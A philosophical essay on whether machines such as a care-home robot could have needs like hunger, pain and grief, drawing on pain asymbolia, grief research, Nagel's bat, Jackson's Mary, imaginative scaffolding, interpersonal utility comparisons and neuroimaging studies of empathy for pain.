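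### Detecting damage and minding it

The nerve endings in human skin signal damage, as does the electronic skin that Man and Damasio discuss. The woman detects a problem in her aching hip, but the ache also bothers her, and she would do a good deal to make it stop.

Occasionally, people with brain injuries seem to detect damage without minding it. In a rare condition called pain asymbolia, patients appear to recognize painful stimuli but don't respond with the usual distress or withdrawal. Griffith and Kind (2023), in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*, quote a patient whom Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described in 1928. When the doctors pricked her palm, she laughed, said that it hurt, and stretched her hand further toward them.

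The most systematic tests come from Berthier and colleagues, who studied six such patients in 1988. They applied heat, pinched and pricked the patients' skin, squeezed their Achilles tendons, and threatened them with slaps and with needles near the eyes. The patients hardly flinched, and some laughed. The researchers also measured three patients' responses to an electric current. These patients called the current painful at 5.1 milliamperes on average, compared with 3.9 for five people without the condition. They could also tolerate far more current once it was painful, since the gap between the level they called painful and the level they found intolerable was more than 600 percent greater than in the comparison group.

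Philosophers disagree about what these patients lack. Nikola Grahek, who brought the condition to philosophers' attention, thought that they feel pain without its unpleasantness. Klein argues in *What pain asymbolia really shows* that they have lost a general capacity to care about the integrity of their bodies. His view explains why they also ignored the threats, which hadn't yet caused them any pain. Gerrans thinks that the patients feel pain in their bodies without feeling that it is theirs, because their brains predict distress that doesn't come.

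Griffith and Kind doubt that the patients are in pain. Many of them had trouble understanding or producing speech, which makes their reports hard to trust. One said that a pinprick hurt, but added that perhaps it was her heart that hurt. In a 1948 study, two patients repeatedly denied that a pinprick hurt, even when it drew blood. Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, accept that the cases are few and ambiguous, but reply that some patients had no language problems and that people whose pain has changed so much might well be unsure how to describe it. They also point to the much more common experience of patients on morphine, who often say that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them.

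The medical evidence linking the condition to the insula is also thin. Berthier and colleagues traced the condition to damage in and around the insula, the region for which Lim and Yalçin propose an artificial counterpart. But the damage often extended into neighboring regions, and *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* reports that no study had reproduced the finding in patients with insula damage.

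Whoever is right about the patients, a skin that signals when it is torn doesn't give the robot anything much like the woman's aching hip. If the patients feel pain that they don't mind, then minding pain takes something more than feeling it. If they feel no pain, then a person can register a harmful stimulus, at close to the usual level, without being in pain.

The dispute matters more to a designer who wants to close the gap. On Grahek's view, something has to make the damage signal itself unpleasant. The designer might let damage raise the robot's drive, so that avoiding damage is rewarding. Klein's view suggests this is too narrow. The robot would need a general tendency to protect its body, so that it would move away from a swinging door that had never hit it. Damage would then steer the robot's behavior the way it steers the woman's, though the robot might still feel nothing.

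### Grief as a need

The woman also misses her husband. If her grief is a lack of company, it may be like hunger after all. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, found that mice need company in much the way they need food. They housed female cagemates separately for up to five days and then reunited them. The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent in contact, and an hour together satisfied the need built up over five days. Some neurons in the hypothalamus were active during isolation and became less active at reunion. When the researchers activated these neurons in one chamber of a cage, mice avoided that chamber, which suggests that isolation is unpleasant.

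These mice were reunited with their old cagemates, however, while a widow can't be reunited with her husband. A volunteer who visits every afternoon may relieve her loneliness without easing her grief. In *Grieving Our Way Back to Meaningfulness*, Cholbi discusses Seneca's advice to replace a lost friend as one would replace a lost cloak. Cholbi replies that a new cloak provides everything the old one did, but a new friend, even one just as good, leaves something missing.

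Animals also distinguish between a lost companion and a substitute. *On the nature of grief* (Dashti and Goncalves, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers took infant macaques away from their mothers. A substitute could help, but only if the infant was already attached to her. Infant pigtail macaques, whose mothers restrict their contact with others, became severely depressed, and adoption by a familiar female didn't help if the infant had no earlier attachment to her. Infant bonnet macaques, which grow up among several "aunts", turned to them when their mothers were gone and rarely became depressed.

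Prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, show something similar. Males separated from their partners spent more time than other males investigating bedding that smelled of the partner, but not bedding that smelled of a stranger. Sadino, Bradeen and colleagues (2023) write in *Prolonged partner separation erodes nucleus accumbens transcriptional signatures of pair bonding* that males can form a new bond four weeks after a separation but not after two. Yet the males they tested at four weeks still preferred their old partner to an unfamiliar vole.

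Grief also fits badly into the drive formula. Suppose we give the woman a variable for her husband's presence, with a set point of 1. When he dies, it drops to 0, and her drive rises from 0 to 1. With β at 1, the reward at that moment is −1. From then on the drive stays at 1, so every later reward from this variable is 0. An agent built this way would suffer only at the moment of his death, because its rewards and punishments come from changes in the drive. A designer could instead make the agent suffer for as long as the drive stayed above 0, but then it would never recover unless the set point moved.

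Perhaps the husband helped his wife regulate herself, and was not himself a quantity she regulated. *Behavioral interactions and emotional engagement with loss-related objects in bereavement* summarizes attachment theory, which holds that people depend on those they love to help them regulate their emotions. On this view, his death disturbs many things at once and also takes away one of her ways of correcting them.

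Philosophical accounts of grief describe an even wider disruption. Cholbi thinks we grieve for people in whom we have invested our practical identities, meaning the descriptions under which we value ourselves and find our lives worth living. The woman was a wife for decades, and much of what she had reason to do depended on her husband. Ratcliffe, Richardson and Millar (2023), in *On the Appropriateness of Grief to Its Object*, hold that we grieve over a loss of life possibilities, which nobody can take in all at once. They cite the writer Joan Didion, who could not give away her dead husband's shoes because he would need them if he came back. Didion knew he was dead, but much of her life still depended on his being there.

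To have a need like this, a machine would have to be attached to a particular individual. It would have to depend on that individual for many of its activities, and favor them over others who were equally useful. The loss would also have to take time to work through. If the robot plans the rest of the week without the husband as soon as someone changes his entry from "living" to "dead", it has lost nothing that resembles what the woman has lost. A robot that had learned its routines around him might adjust more slowly and keep setting out his cup, but this would be weak evidence of grief, because a habit can outlast its purpose without any attachment.

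A machine might come closer to other kinds of grief. Ratcliffe and Richardson (2022), in *Grief over Non-Death Losses*, argue that people who grieve over an injury or a lost ability also experience the loss of possibilities that were integral to their lives. A robot that permanently lost an arm would lose possibilities too. Whether those possibilities had been integral to anything would depend on how much of the robot's activity had been organized around the arm.

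### Backups, copies and spare parts

Most machines can recover from losses that people can't. A technician can replace a torn panel of the robot's electronic skin in a few minutes, and surgeons can replace the woman's hip, but they can't replace her brain. If the robot's computer fails, its owner can load yesterday's backup onto a new one, and the robot loses only a day.

If a care home runs five robots on copies of the same software and one is destroyed in a fall down the stairs, it is unclear whether anything has died. The answer may depend on how much that robot had learned that the others hadn't. A robot with a year of unshared experience has more to lose than one that sends everything it learns to the others each night.

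Backups therefore make a machine's destruction less like a person's death. They make less difference when a machine loses someone it is attached to. If a robot did become attached to the woman, it would be as unable to replace her as her family would, because no technician could restore her from a copy, though a robot attached to another robot might soon get its companion back from a backup.

Machines don't have to be replaceable. A designer could also leave out backups, or build a machine whose learning depended so closely on its particular body that a copy of what it had learned would not work in another body. But making machines replaceable is cheap and convenient, and an owner would need a strong reason to give that up.

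### Structure or material

Suppose a robot's low charge steered its behavior just as hunger steers the woman's, and running out of charge did it permanent damage. Would it still matter that the robot's need involves lithium and the woman's involves sugar?

One argument for answering no starts from offline simulation, which uses the connections between desires, beliefs and decisions. The aide can do this without knowing anything about the chemistry of digestion. Keramati and Gutkin devised their theory for animals, but Yoshida and Man could apply it to software because it describes relations among states without specifying what the states are made of. People's bodies also differ. Someone with diabetes may rely on an electronic pump to deliver insulin, and people don't suppose that this stops her from empathizing with someone who is hungry.

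However, much of what the aide has to understand depends on what the body is made of. Hungry people's hands shake partly because of adrenaline, and no one would expect that from a general description of a set point and a drive. A designer could add each such effect to the robot, but only after learning about it. The robot's hunger would then contain only what the designer already knew about human hunger, so simulating it would add little to a good description.

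What a machine is made of may also determine whether a need is really its own. A programmer can halve a simulated agent's hunger without feeding it, by changing its set point from 1 to 0.5. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* proposes using soft materials to make a machine vulnerable. In the electronic skin, the material that tears also signals the tear. Man and Damasio also cite work on soft electronics that heal themselves, which would make damage to a machine more like a wound. A programmer can't edit away a tear in the material but could still make the machine ignore the signal, which would leave it rather like a patient with asymbolia.

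This reason for soft bodies requires needs that depend on the machine's physical condition, but it doesn't require living tissue. A rigid robot with worn joints and no spare parts would have some of those needs. The argument from shaking hands is more demanding, because it favors a body whose reactions resemble a human body's in detail. A robot could therefore have a stake in its own condition and still be a poor model of the hungry woman.

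If a shared structure is enough to make two needs alike, the premise that machine needs differ in kind is false for hunger, at least in a suitably designed machine. It may also be false for the part of pain that steers behavior. The premise is more plausible for grief, but the obstacle there is that the machine lacks an attachment, which the right material alone would not supply. If material matters, the premise is more plausible for all three, but the differences are a matter of degree and a designer could reduce many of them.

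### What existing machines regulate

The vulnerable machine that Man and Damasio describe is only a proposal. Chatbots and other systems built on large language models, which are programs trained to predict and produce text, are very different. In *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, Currie (2026) argues that the model GPT-4o has no needs that anyone could meet, because it prefers no state of affairs for itself. The argument is philosophical and concerns an older model, whose internal workings Currie did not measure.

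How companies run these models somewhat supports her conclusion about needs. A data center's equipment cools and powers the processors, and a chatbot ordinarily gets no reading of their temperature or power supply. The numbers it learned in training stay fixed while it answers questions, so a power cut interrupts it but doesn't degrade it.

The closest thing to low charge is a limit on computing. A system that works on long tasks can receive a running count of how much text it may still process and shorten its work as it nears the limit. It then has a variable, a sensor and a means of correction. But reaching the limit only ends the session, and the next one starts with the same model. A company could also put a language model in charge of cooling the building that houses the model's processors. The model would then regulate the temperature of its own hardware, but it could do the job equally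 well for a building on another continent.

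## Whether one can imagine a feeling one has never had

People can imagine things that have never happened to them, such as winning the lottery or being shipwrecked. So even if low charge differs in kind from hunger, the robot might still be able to imagine being hungry. This would contradict the argument's third premise, which is that self-simulation can produce only the kinds of states that one's own needs give rise to.

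### Bats, tomatoes and durians

The best-known argument for such a limit is in Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974). Bats find their way by detecting the echoes of their own high-pitched sounds, and Nagel sees no reason to think that this resembles anything people can experience or imagine. A man who imagines having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day learns only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Imagination has to work with material from one's own experience, and Nagel thinks we cannot arrive at the bat's experience by adding to, subtracting from or modifying ours. Similarly, if the robot imagines its arm shaking while it watches the dining-room door, it learns at most what it would be like for a robot to behave like a hungry woman.

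In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) describes Mary, a scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about color vision. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she still seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts, and he thought the same reasoning applied to tastes and bodily sensations. A robot that had read everything written about hunger would seem to be in the same position as Mary inside the room.

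In *What Mary Didn't Know*, Jackson (1986) writes that "powers of imagination are not to the point" of his argument. He claims only that Mary does not know what seeing red is like, and leaves open whether she could imagine it. So the argument doesn't directly support the third premise. Jackson later gave up the argument in *Postscript on Qualia*. He came to think that one could in principle deduce the redness of red from enough physical information about our world. If the same is true of hunger, a machine with enough information about human bodies could in principle work out what hunger is like without simulating anything, though such a machine may be far beyond what a designer could build.

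In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches "something you could not have learned without having that kind of experience" (quoted in *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination*). Her examples include tasting durian, an Asian fruit, for the first time and having a child. According to Paul, no amount of babysitting, reading, talking to parents or trying to imagine it will tell someone what becoming a parent is like. Kind (2018), in *What Imagination Teaches*, adds that people often describe the death of a parent or a child as life-changing in a similar way. If grief is such an experience, then an aide who has never lost anyone can't imagine the woman's grief either, and the limit exists between people as well as between people and machines.

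### What empathy needs to know

Knowing facts about an experience, predicting behavior, and knowing what the experience is like usually go together, but a person can have one without the others. Mary can state many facts about red and predict that drivers will stop at a red light, but she doesn't know what seeing red is like. A hungry toddler knows what his hunger is like, but he doesn't know what causes it and couldn't tell anyone that he is about to throw his cup. Someone can also know plenty of facts and still predict badly, like a doctor who understands the hormones of hunger but is surprised when a hungry woman snaps at him.

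The abilities people call empathy use these kinds of knowledge differently. Cognitive empathy requires only enough facts to tell hunger from cold or fear. Predicting behavior helps, because a wrong prediction suggests that the empathizer has picked the wrong state. But people who complain that nobody understands them often want more than a correct label. Jackson thinks that when Mary sees her first tomato, she will realize how impoverished her conception of other people's mental lives has been. Even a robot that always knew when to call the kitchen could have the same gap in its understanding of the woman if it had never felt hunger.

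Affective empathy requires more, because if the target's state feels like something, an empathizer that comes to share it will find out what it feels like. Care seems to require less than that. To want the woman to be better off, the robot has to represent her hunger as bad for her, and to act well it needs some idea of how bad the hunger is and what would relieve it. Mary could learn that much about pain by watching what people will do to avoid it. The third premise therefore threatens affective empathy and the fuller sort of understanding much more directly than it threatens prediction or help.

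Philosophers also disagree about what Mary lacks. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that she learns no new fact when she sees the tomato. In Lewis's version, she gains the abilities to imagine seeing red, to recognize it and to remember it. Jackson replied by imagining that Mary, after her release, remembers a lecture on skepticism about other minds and starts to worry whether other people's experiences are like hers. Her abilities stay the same while she worries, so Jackson concluded that she must be worrying about a fact. If Lewis is right that knowing what an experience is like is an ability to imagine it, we can ask whether someone could acquire that ability without having the experience, since people acquire most abilities by practice.

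### Building on neighboring experiences

David Hume described a man who has seen every shade of blue except one. If someone lays out the other shades from darkest to lightest, the man will notice a gap where the missing shade should be. Hume thought the man could then picture it. This counts against Hume's rule that our simple ideas are copies of earlier experiences, but he considered the case too unusual to justify giving up the rule.

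Kind thinks such cases are common. She calls the method imaginative scaffolding, which means starting from experiences one has had and adding, removing or changing parts until one arrives at the new one. Someone who has hiked other desert trails and seen pictures of an oasis can work out roughly what a hike to an oasis is like. Nagel and Paul can accept this, since they claim only that some kinds of experience are too new for scaffolding to work. Kind replies that it is hard to say which kinds those are. Climbers say that Everest changed their lives, but an experienced climber has already been on high mountains, used ice axes and oxygen masks, and been in danger and exhausted. Climbing Everest is a new kind of experience for her only if it counts as a kind of its own, and by that standard eating each new strawberry would be a new kind of experience too.

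This is a problem for the argument about machines. If one sorts needs into broad kinds, low charge and hunger belong together and the second premise is false. If one sorts them into narrow kinds, the third premise becomes hard to believe, because people seem able to imagine feelings similar to those they have had. The argument needs a way of sorting on which machine needs fall outside the human kinds and one cannot imagine the feelings that go with a kind of need one has never had.

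Kind's other main argument is that imagining is a skill. Most of us would not guess that a grown man could fold himself into a small glass box until we saw a contortionist do it, and we may be just as wrong about what a gifted imaginer can do. In *Learning to Imagine* (2022), she discusses how people might train the skill. She suspects that few prospective parents spend more than a few minutes trying to imagine parental love before concluding that they can't.

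Kind's evidence that imagination can supply a new feeling is weaker. She describes the inventor Nikola Tesla, who designed and ran machines in his head before he put anything on paper, and Temple Grandin, an animal scientist who imagined her cattle-handling equipment from a cow's point of view and correctly predicted how it would work. Because Grandin imagined the perspective of another species, her success is encouraging for a robot that has to deal with people. But she predicted how the equipment would perform, and it could have performed just as well if she had been wrong about what the cows felt. A few people in Kind's audiences offered more relevant evidence. They told her that they had seriously tried to imagine parental love before having children and had got it more or less right. However, they said so after becoming parents, when they could compare the two feelings only from memory.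 Kind leaves open whether someone who imagines a new form of love produces that feeling or only something that resembles it.

She also allows that Mary may be an exception, along with anyone trying to imagine an entirely new sense. But she sees some hope even there in Paul Churchland's comparison with music. Trained musicians can imagine an unfamiliar chord from a list of its notes, although a chord sounds like a single thing to an untrained listener. Perhaps color also has parts that nobody has learned to notice. Hunger is a better candidate than color for being imagined from its parts, because several of them are obvious to anyone who has missed a meal.

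### From falling charge to hunger

Suppose the robot tries to build hunger in this way. Its rewards, as before, come from reductions in drive.

The robot starts with its own falling charge, which gives it the idea of a supply that runs down whatever one does and that only one kind of thing can restore. It then replaces the charging dock with lunch and itself with the woman, who has not had lunch and cannot make it come sooner.

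Next it adds how its options narrow as its battery drains. With a full battery it can visit any of the home's forty rooms and get back to the dock. At 30 percent it can visit perhaps fifteen, and at 15 percent only the four nearest. From this it can imagine a morning when it gradually stops considering the garden and the television lounge because they are in the wrong direction.

The robot then adds urgency. Under the squared formula, a fall in charge from 0.3 to 0.2 raises its drive five times as much as a fall from 0.9 to 0.8. So the robot has its own example of a shortage in which each further loss matters more than the last, and it can use that example to imagine why another ten minutes' wait is harder on the woman at one o'clock than it would have been at eleven.

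Hunger keeps interrupting the woman, while low charge doesn't interrupt the robot. But something else may interrupt the robot, such as a collision alarm that halts whatever it is doing. It can then imagine a low-charge signal that interrupts it in the same way, every few seconds, until it charges. A system interrupted this often would answer questions badly and lose its place in a conversation. The robot might now expect the woman to be curt with anyone who asks about the television, which it could not have predicted from low charge alone.

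The robot seems to learn something from this, though Jean-Paul Sartre would have objected that one can find in an image only what one has put into it. Nobody told the robot that the woman would turn down a walk in the garden she loves, but it could predict this by running the parts together and seeing which choice resulted. However, the self-simulation works only with the help of facts about the target. Before the robot could borrow the alarm, it had to know that hunger interrupts people, and it would have learned that from people.

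The construction leaves out the hollow feeling in the stomach and the way soup smells different when one is hungry. Hume's man has seen the shades next to the missing one, whereas the robot has no bodily feelings close to hunger. It can place hunger on a scale of urgency, much as Mary can say that orange lies between red and yellow.

Another, more basic obstacle may be that Kind's method starts from experiences, and it isn't clear that the robot has any. If low charge and collision alarms feel like nothing to the robot, combining them will produce a more complicated state that also feels like nothing. The combination would still be a useful model of what hunger does. It is a counterexample to the third premise if a simulation only has to match a state's effects, but not if it has to match the feeling.

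### How bad is it?

Knowing what the woman's hunger will make her do isn't enough to determine how much her hunger matters. Suppose the lift is broken, and the only free aide can carry the woman's lunch upstairs or push the robot to its dock, but needs an hour to do both. Which should the robot ask for first?

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes two comparisons of utility that bear on such choices. Utility is a number for how strongly someone prefers a situation or how satisfied they are with it. We can compare levels of utility to find out who is worse off, or differences in utility to find out who would gain more from help. These may be different people. For example, a resident with a stomach bug may feel worse than anyone else in the building but gain nothing from lunch. Decisions about help mostly depend on the differences, as when Harsanyi wonders which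 of his friends would most enjoy a ticket to a Mozart concert.

Economists can measure how strongly a person prefers some outcomes to others by looking at her choices between gambles. They can assign a value of 1 to the woman's best outcome, lunch now, and 0 to her worst, no lunch. If she is indifferent between lunch in an hour and a coin toss between those two outcomes, then lunch in an hour has a value of 0.5. But this method doesn't show how her preferences compare with anyone else's. Vlaovic (2006) explains in *Utility Comparisons Naturalized* that one can multiply all of a person's values by the same positive number, or add the same number to all of them, and they will represent her choices just as well.

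Suppose the robot has measured the woman's preferences perfectly, and its own in the same way. The table gives both sets of values. In the last column, the woman's best and worst outcomes are ten times as far apart as the robot's.

| Outcome | Woman, scale of 0 to 1 | Robot, scale of 0 to 1 | Woman, if her range is ten times the robot's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch or charging now | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Lunch or charging in an hour | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 |
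| No lunch or charging today | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from going first | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 |

If the robot compares the two scales directly, it will ask to go first, because it would gain 0.6 and the woman only 0.5. If the last column is right, she would gain more than eight times as much as the robot. Yet the robot is right about her preferences taken by themselves, since it has her outcomes in the right order and the gaps between them in the right proportions, and would correctly predict every gamble she would accept. The economist Stanley Jevons raised this difficulty in 1871, writing that one mind might, for all we know, be a thousand times more susceptible than another.

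Harsanyi tried to solve the problem by relying on what people have in common. He writes the utility of person i in position A as:

U_i(A_i) = V(A_i, R_i)

A_i stands for the resources i has in that position, and R_i lists the personal characteristics, such as upbringing and genetic make-up, that make i's reactions differ from other people's. V is the same function for everyone and represents the psychological laws that determine how much satisfaction these produce. To judge how much lunch matters to the woman, the aide asks how much it would matter to herself if she had the woman's characteristics as well as the woman's empty stomach. This assumes what Harsanyi called the similarity postulate, that after allowing for known differences in taste, education and the like, different people's basic psychological reactions will be much the same. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal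 utility comparisons*, notes that Harsanyi defended it as the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis.

Harsanyi admits that nobody knows much about V, and he expects serious errors when people judge others from very different backgrounds. He thinks comparisons are fairly safe for the ordinary pleasures and calamities of life, but he sees no hope of judging how much other people enjoy an esoteric form of abstract art that leaves him cold. Hunger is an ordinary calamity to the aide, but it may be more like the abstract art to the robot.

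A further limit, according to Adler (2014) in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*, is that an observer could not acquire some characteristics without becoming someone else. In an example that Gandjour reports, someone born in 1980 cannot have been born in the first century BC. Adler proposes that the observer should judge a person's life out of sympathy for that person, without imagining being them. The robot could attempt this, since it would not have to pretend to have a stomach. But Gandjour argues that with Adler's method, as with Harsanyi's, an observer can learn which outcomes are better but not by how much.

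### Whether simulation can measure strength

In *Simulation and interpersonal utility* (1995), the simulation theorist Alvin Goldman claimed that ordinary people compare one another's welfare by simulation, and that simulation is a reliable way to do so. If the aide simulates the hungry woman and then a man whose room is cold, both resulting states are in the aide's mind, so she can compare them as she would any two states of her own. This gives her a common scale, but it is accurate only if the woman and the man each react about as strongly as the aide does when she simulates them.

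Rossi (2014), in *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered*, examines the claim that simulation is reliable. He does not reject it outright, and concludes that there may be room for a scientifically acceptable solution under certain conditions. His earlier paper, *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons* (2006), explains why such a solution needs conditions. It starts with two children choosing soup for lunch. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomato soup repulsive, while Eve mildly prefers the tomato. They agree on the chowder because both are convinced that Adam's preference is stronger. Rossi accepts that people make such comparisons easily, but denies that this shows there is a fact about whose preference is stronger. Adam's behavior depends on how his desires compare with each other, so a theory that also compares them with Eve's will explain nothing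 more about it.

People's general similarity may not justify assuming that they are alike in this respect too. Rossi (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of utility*, considers two arguments for that assumption, one from its value as an explanation and one from innate human psychology, and finds that both fail. He still thinks interpersonal comparisons can be justified if beliefs can gain support by fitting together with other beliefs. That standard is reasonable for the aide and the woman, who share a species and have both been hungry, but a robot would have much less to support its comparisons.

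Vlaovic hopes to find the missing fact in the brain. He adopts a theory of desire on which facts about learning can settle how strong one person's desire is compared with another's. This may work for people, whose brains learn in similar ways. But the robot's designer chose the constant β that sets the size of every reward. If she changed it from 1 to 10, each reward would be ten times as large, but the robot's best course of action would stay the same. It would be strange if this change made charging ten times as important relative to the woman's lunch.

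So the robot has no good reason to use its own low charge as a unit to measure her hunger. It could instead look at what people give up for food. Harsanyi treats willingness to take risks as evidence of how much someone wants a thing, and gives the example of a person who risks his life to escape a regime that has barred him from university. We can use this evidence to compare how much two individuals want something only if they have roughly the same to lose. That is plausible for two people who risk their lives, but a robot that is backed up every night may be risking only a day's memories when it risks destruction.

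However, most of a care-home robot's choices are between residents. To decide whether the hungry woman or the man in the cold room should get attention first, it has to compare the two residents, and the similarity postulate is most plausible for comparisons of this kind. Only a robot with needs of its own also has to weigh those needs against the residents'.

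## Evidence from people who lack, or share, the target's experience

Jackson's Mary is imaginary, but a few real people have never felt physical pain. If self-simulation is limited to the kinds of need one has, as the argument's third premise holds, they cannot simulate what a resident feels when she shuts her fingers in a door. Whether this would stop them from understanding her depends partly on whether people who can feel pain use that ability when they see someone else get hurt.

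### Whether seeing pain reuses one's own pain processing

Neuroscientists have studied this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks activity in different parts of the brain by measuring changes in blood oxygen. Many studies found that two regions become active both when volunteers are in pain and when they see that someone else is. These are the front of the insula and the middle of the cingulate cortex, a strip on the inner surface of each half of the brain. Both regions seem to have more to do with how unpleasant a pain is than with where it is. Many researchers concluded that people understand another's pain through the same representations they use when in pain themselves, much as the perception-action model predicts.

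The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 imaging studies that found activity in these two regions to be among the most common results for tasks of every kind. An aide whose insula responds when the door closes on the woman's fingers may be in a state related to pain, or something may just have caught her attention. Two different groups of neurons in the same small area can also look like one group on a scan.

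Krishnan and colleagues therefore looked for patterns across the whole brain that tracked pain intensity. Twenty-eight volunteers felt painful heat on the forearm or foot, at 46, 47 or 48°C, and in a separate session looked at photographs of injuries to other people's hands and feet. They rated the intensity each time. For the volunteers' own pain, the researchers used a pattern from earlier work that gives each point in the brain a positive or negative weight. They scored each scan by multiplying the activity at each point by its weight and adding the results. They then worked out a second pattern that predicted the ratings of the photographs, and tested it on people whose scans had not contributed to it. The table gives the percentage of volunteers for whom each pattern scored more intense pain higher than less intense pain. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

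| Pattern | Volunteer's own pain | Other people's pain |
|---|---|---|
| Own-pain pattern | 100% | 32% |
| Observed-pain pattern | 64% | 100% |

Neither the 32 percent nor the 64 percent differed reliably from chance. The own-pain pattern relied on the insula, the cingulate cortex and areas that process bodily sensation. The observed-pain pattern relied mostly on areas people use to think about other people's thoughts. The two patterns also separated shocks from pictures of injuries in another group of 15 volunteers.

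Krishnan and colleagues told their 28 volunteers to imagine that the injuries in the photographs were happening to their own bodies, as Smith's man does when he thinks of his brother on the rack. The volunteers rated the imagined injuries about as intense as the heat, yet the brain activity that tracked these ratings did not resemble the activity that tracked real pain. However, heat and photographs differ in ways unrelated to empathy, and Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not the most sensitive way to find what two conditions share. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, mention another pattern analysis that did find something in the insula common to people's own pain and the pain they observed.

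Brain scans show only which brain activity accompanies which experience. A more direct test is to change how much pain people feel and see whether their judgments of other people's pain change too. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, studied 102 volunteers, 49 of whom took an inert pill they believed was a powerful painkiller. Each volunteer received painful electric shocks, and so did another person in the scanner room. The pill group rated their own pain 0.79 standard deviations lower than the other volunteers did. They also rated the other person's pain 0.52 standard deviations lower, and the unpleasantness of witnessing it 0.44 lower, even though the researchers had told them that the other person's pain was unchanged. Their activity in the insula and cingulate cortex was also lower, both for their own shocks and for the other person's.

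In a second experiment, Rütgen and colleagues gave the placebo to 50 people and then gave half of them naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids. Naltrexone canceled the placebo's effect. The people who took it rated their own pain 0.62 standard deviations higher than those who didn't, and the other person's pain 0.70 standard deviations higher.

So people's own pain, or the system that regulates it, seems to affect how they judge someone else's. It is less clear how specific the effect is, because the pill might have made people calmer about unpleasant things in general. *Beyond Sharing Unpleasant Affect* (Rütgen, Wirth and colleagues, 2021) found that the pill also made unpleasant touch seem less unpleasant, whether it happened to the participants or to someone else. Blocking opioids undid the effect for pain but not for touch, which suggests that at least part of the effect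 on pain is specific to pain.

The effect also seems to involve how bad pain is, not where it is. Hartmann and colleagues rubbed an inert gel on the right hands of 45 people, all of whom then felt less pain in that hand than in the left. The participants looked at pictures of other people having everyday accidents with one hand or the other. If they had been using their own right hand as a model of someone else's, injured right hands should have seemed less painful than injured left hands. But neither their ratings nor the activity in brain areas that register bodily sensation differed between the two.

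In the most recent experiment, *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) wanted to rule out the influence of people's expectations about painkillers. They gave 35 volunteers naltrexone in one session and an inert pill in another, and described both as contrast agents for the scanner. Based on the theory of opioids, they predicted that naltrexone would make people more sensitive to their own pain and to other people's. Volunteers on naltrexone rated their own shocks as less painful and found it less unpleasant to watch another person being shocked. Their ratings of the other person's pain did not change significantly, nor did the time they could keep a hand in cold water. Their own pain and their distress at another's pain therefore changed together, but in the opposite direction from the prediction. Braunstein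 and colleagues also note that the placebo experiments all come from their own laboratory in Vienna, though others have reported similar results with the painkiller acetaminophen.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences between people. Up to a quarter of people say they feel pain when they see someone else in pain. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (Li, Racey and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 students who said this with 25 who did not. An arrow on a screen showed whether the student or the experimenter was about to get a shock, though the experimenter only pretended to get hers. The researchers then tried to tell from each student's brain activity who the shock was for. They were less accurate for the students who feel other people's pain, as one would expect if those students' brains respond more similarly to their own pain and other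 people's.

The remaining three-quarters or so of people report no pain when they watch someone else get hurt, but they can usually tell that it hurts. Their own pain may affect how bad they think the other person's pain is, much as thirst affected the judgments of people leaving the gym, but they could still understand that pain in some other way.

### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain lack ordinary physical pain from birth. In one form of the condition, a genetic mutation stops signals of injury from reaching the brain, while touch and most other senses still work. These people are about as close as anyone comes to being Mary, because they constantly hear about pain and see it in others but have felt little or none themselves.

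Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared such patients with healthy people in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). The two groups' ratings of how much painful situations described in words would hurt did not differ. The patients were also about as likely as the healthy people to infer pain from a facial expression. But when they watched video clips of painful events in which nobody's reaction could be seen or heard, the patients gave significantly lower pain ratings, disagreed more with each other, and found the clips less disturbing.

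An aide with this condition would therefore probably judge the pain well if the resident whose fingers were caught in the door cried out. She would be more likely to misjudge the pain of a resident who could not show it, perhaps because a stroke had paralyzed his face and taken away his speech. She would have to judge from the accident alone, and might well think it trivial.

This is the clearest evidence that having felt pain helps people understand it. A person who has shut her fingers in a door can use that memory, or the wince it produces, to estimate how bad another such accident is. But the result doesn't prove that she simulates the other person's pain. People who feel pain also learn many ordinary facts about it from their own accidents, such as that a paper cut hurts more than you'd expect from looking at it. The patients may have lacked some of this knowledge, in which case their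 theory of pain was incomplete.

Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron then scanned 13 patients and 13 healthy people as they watched body parts being injured in one experiment and faces in pain in another, and tried to imagine how the person felt (Jarrett, 2009, *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*). The researchers expected less activity in the patients' insula and cingulate cortex, because the patients had no pain experience of their own to draw on, according to a passage from the study quoted in ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research*. But these regions responded in the patients too. Danziger's team concluded that the activity probably reflects the emotional significance of what people see rather than an automatic copy of the pain.

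The two groups still differed in other ways. In the healthy people, but not the patients, activity in the insula and cingulate cortex correlated with physical arousal, which suggests that the healthy people's bodies were taking part in the response. In the patients alone, scores on an empathy questionnaire correlated with activity in regions along the brain's midline, which people use to take another person's perspective. The patients may have been compensating for the missing bodily response by thinking harder about what the other person was going through.

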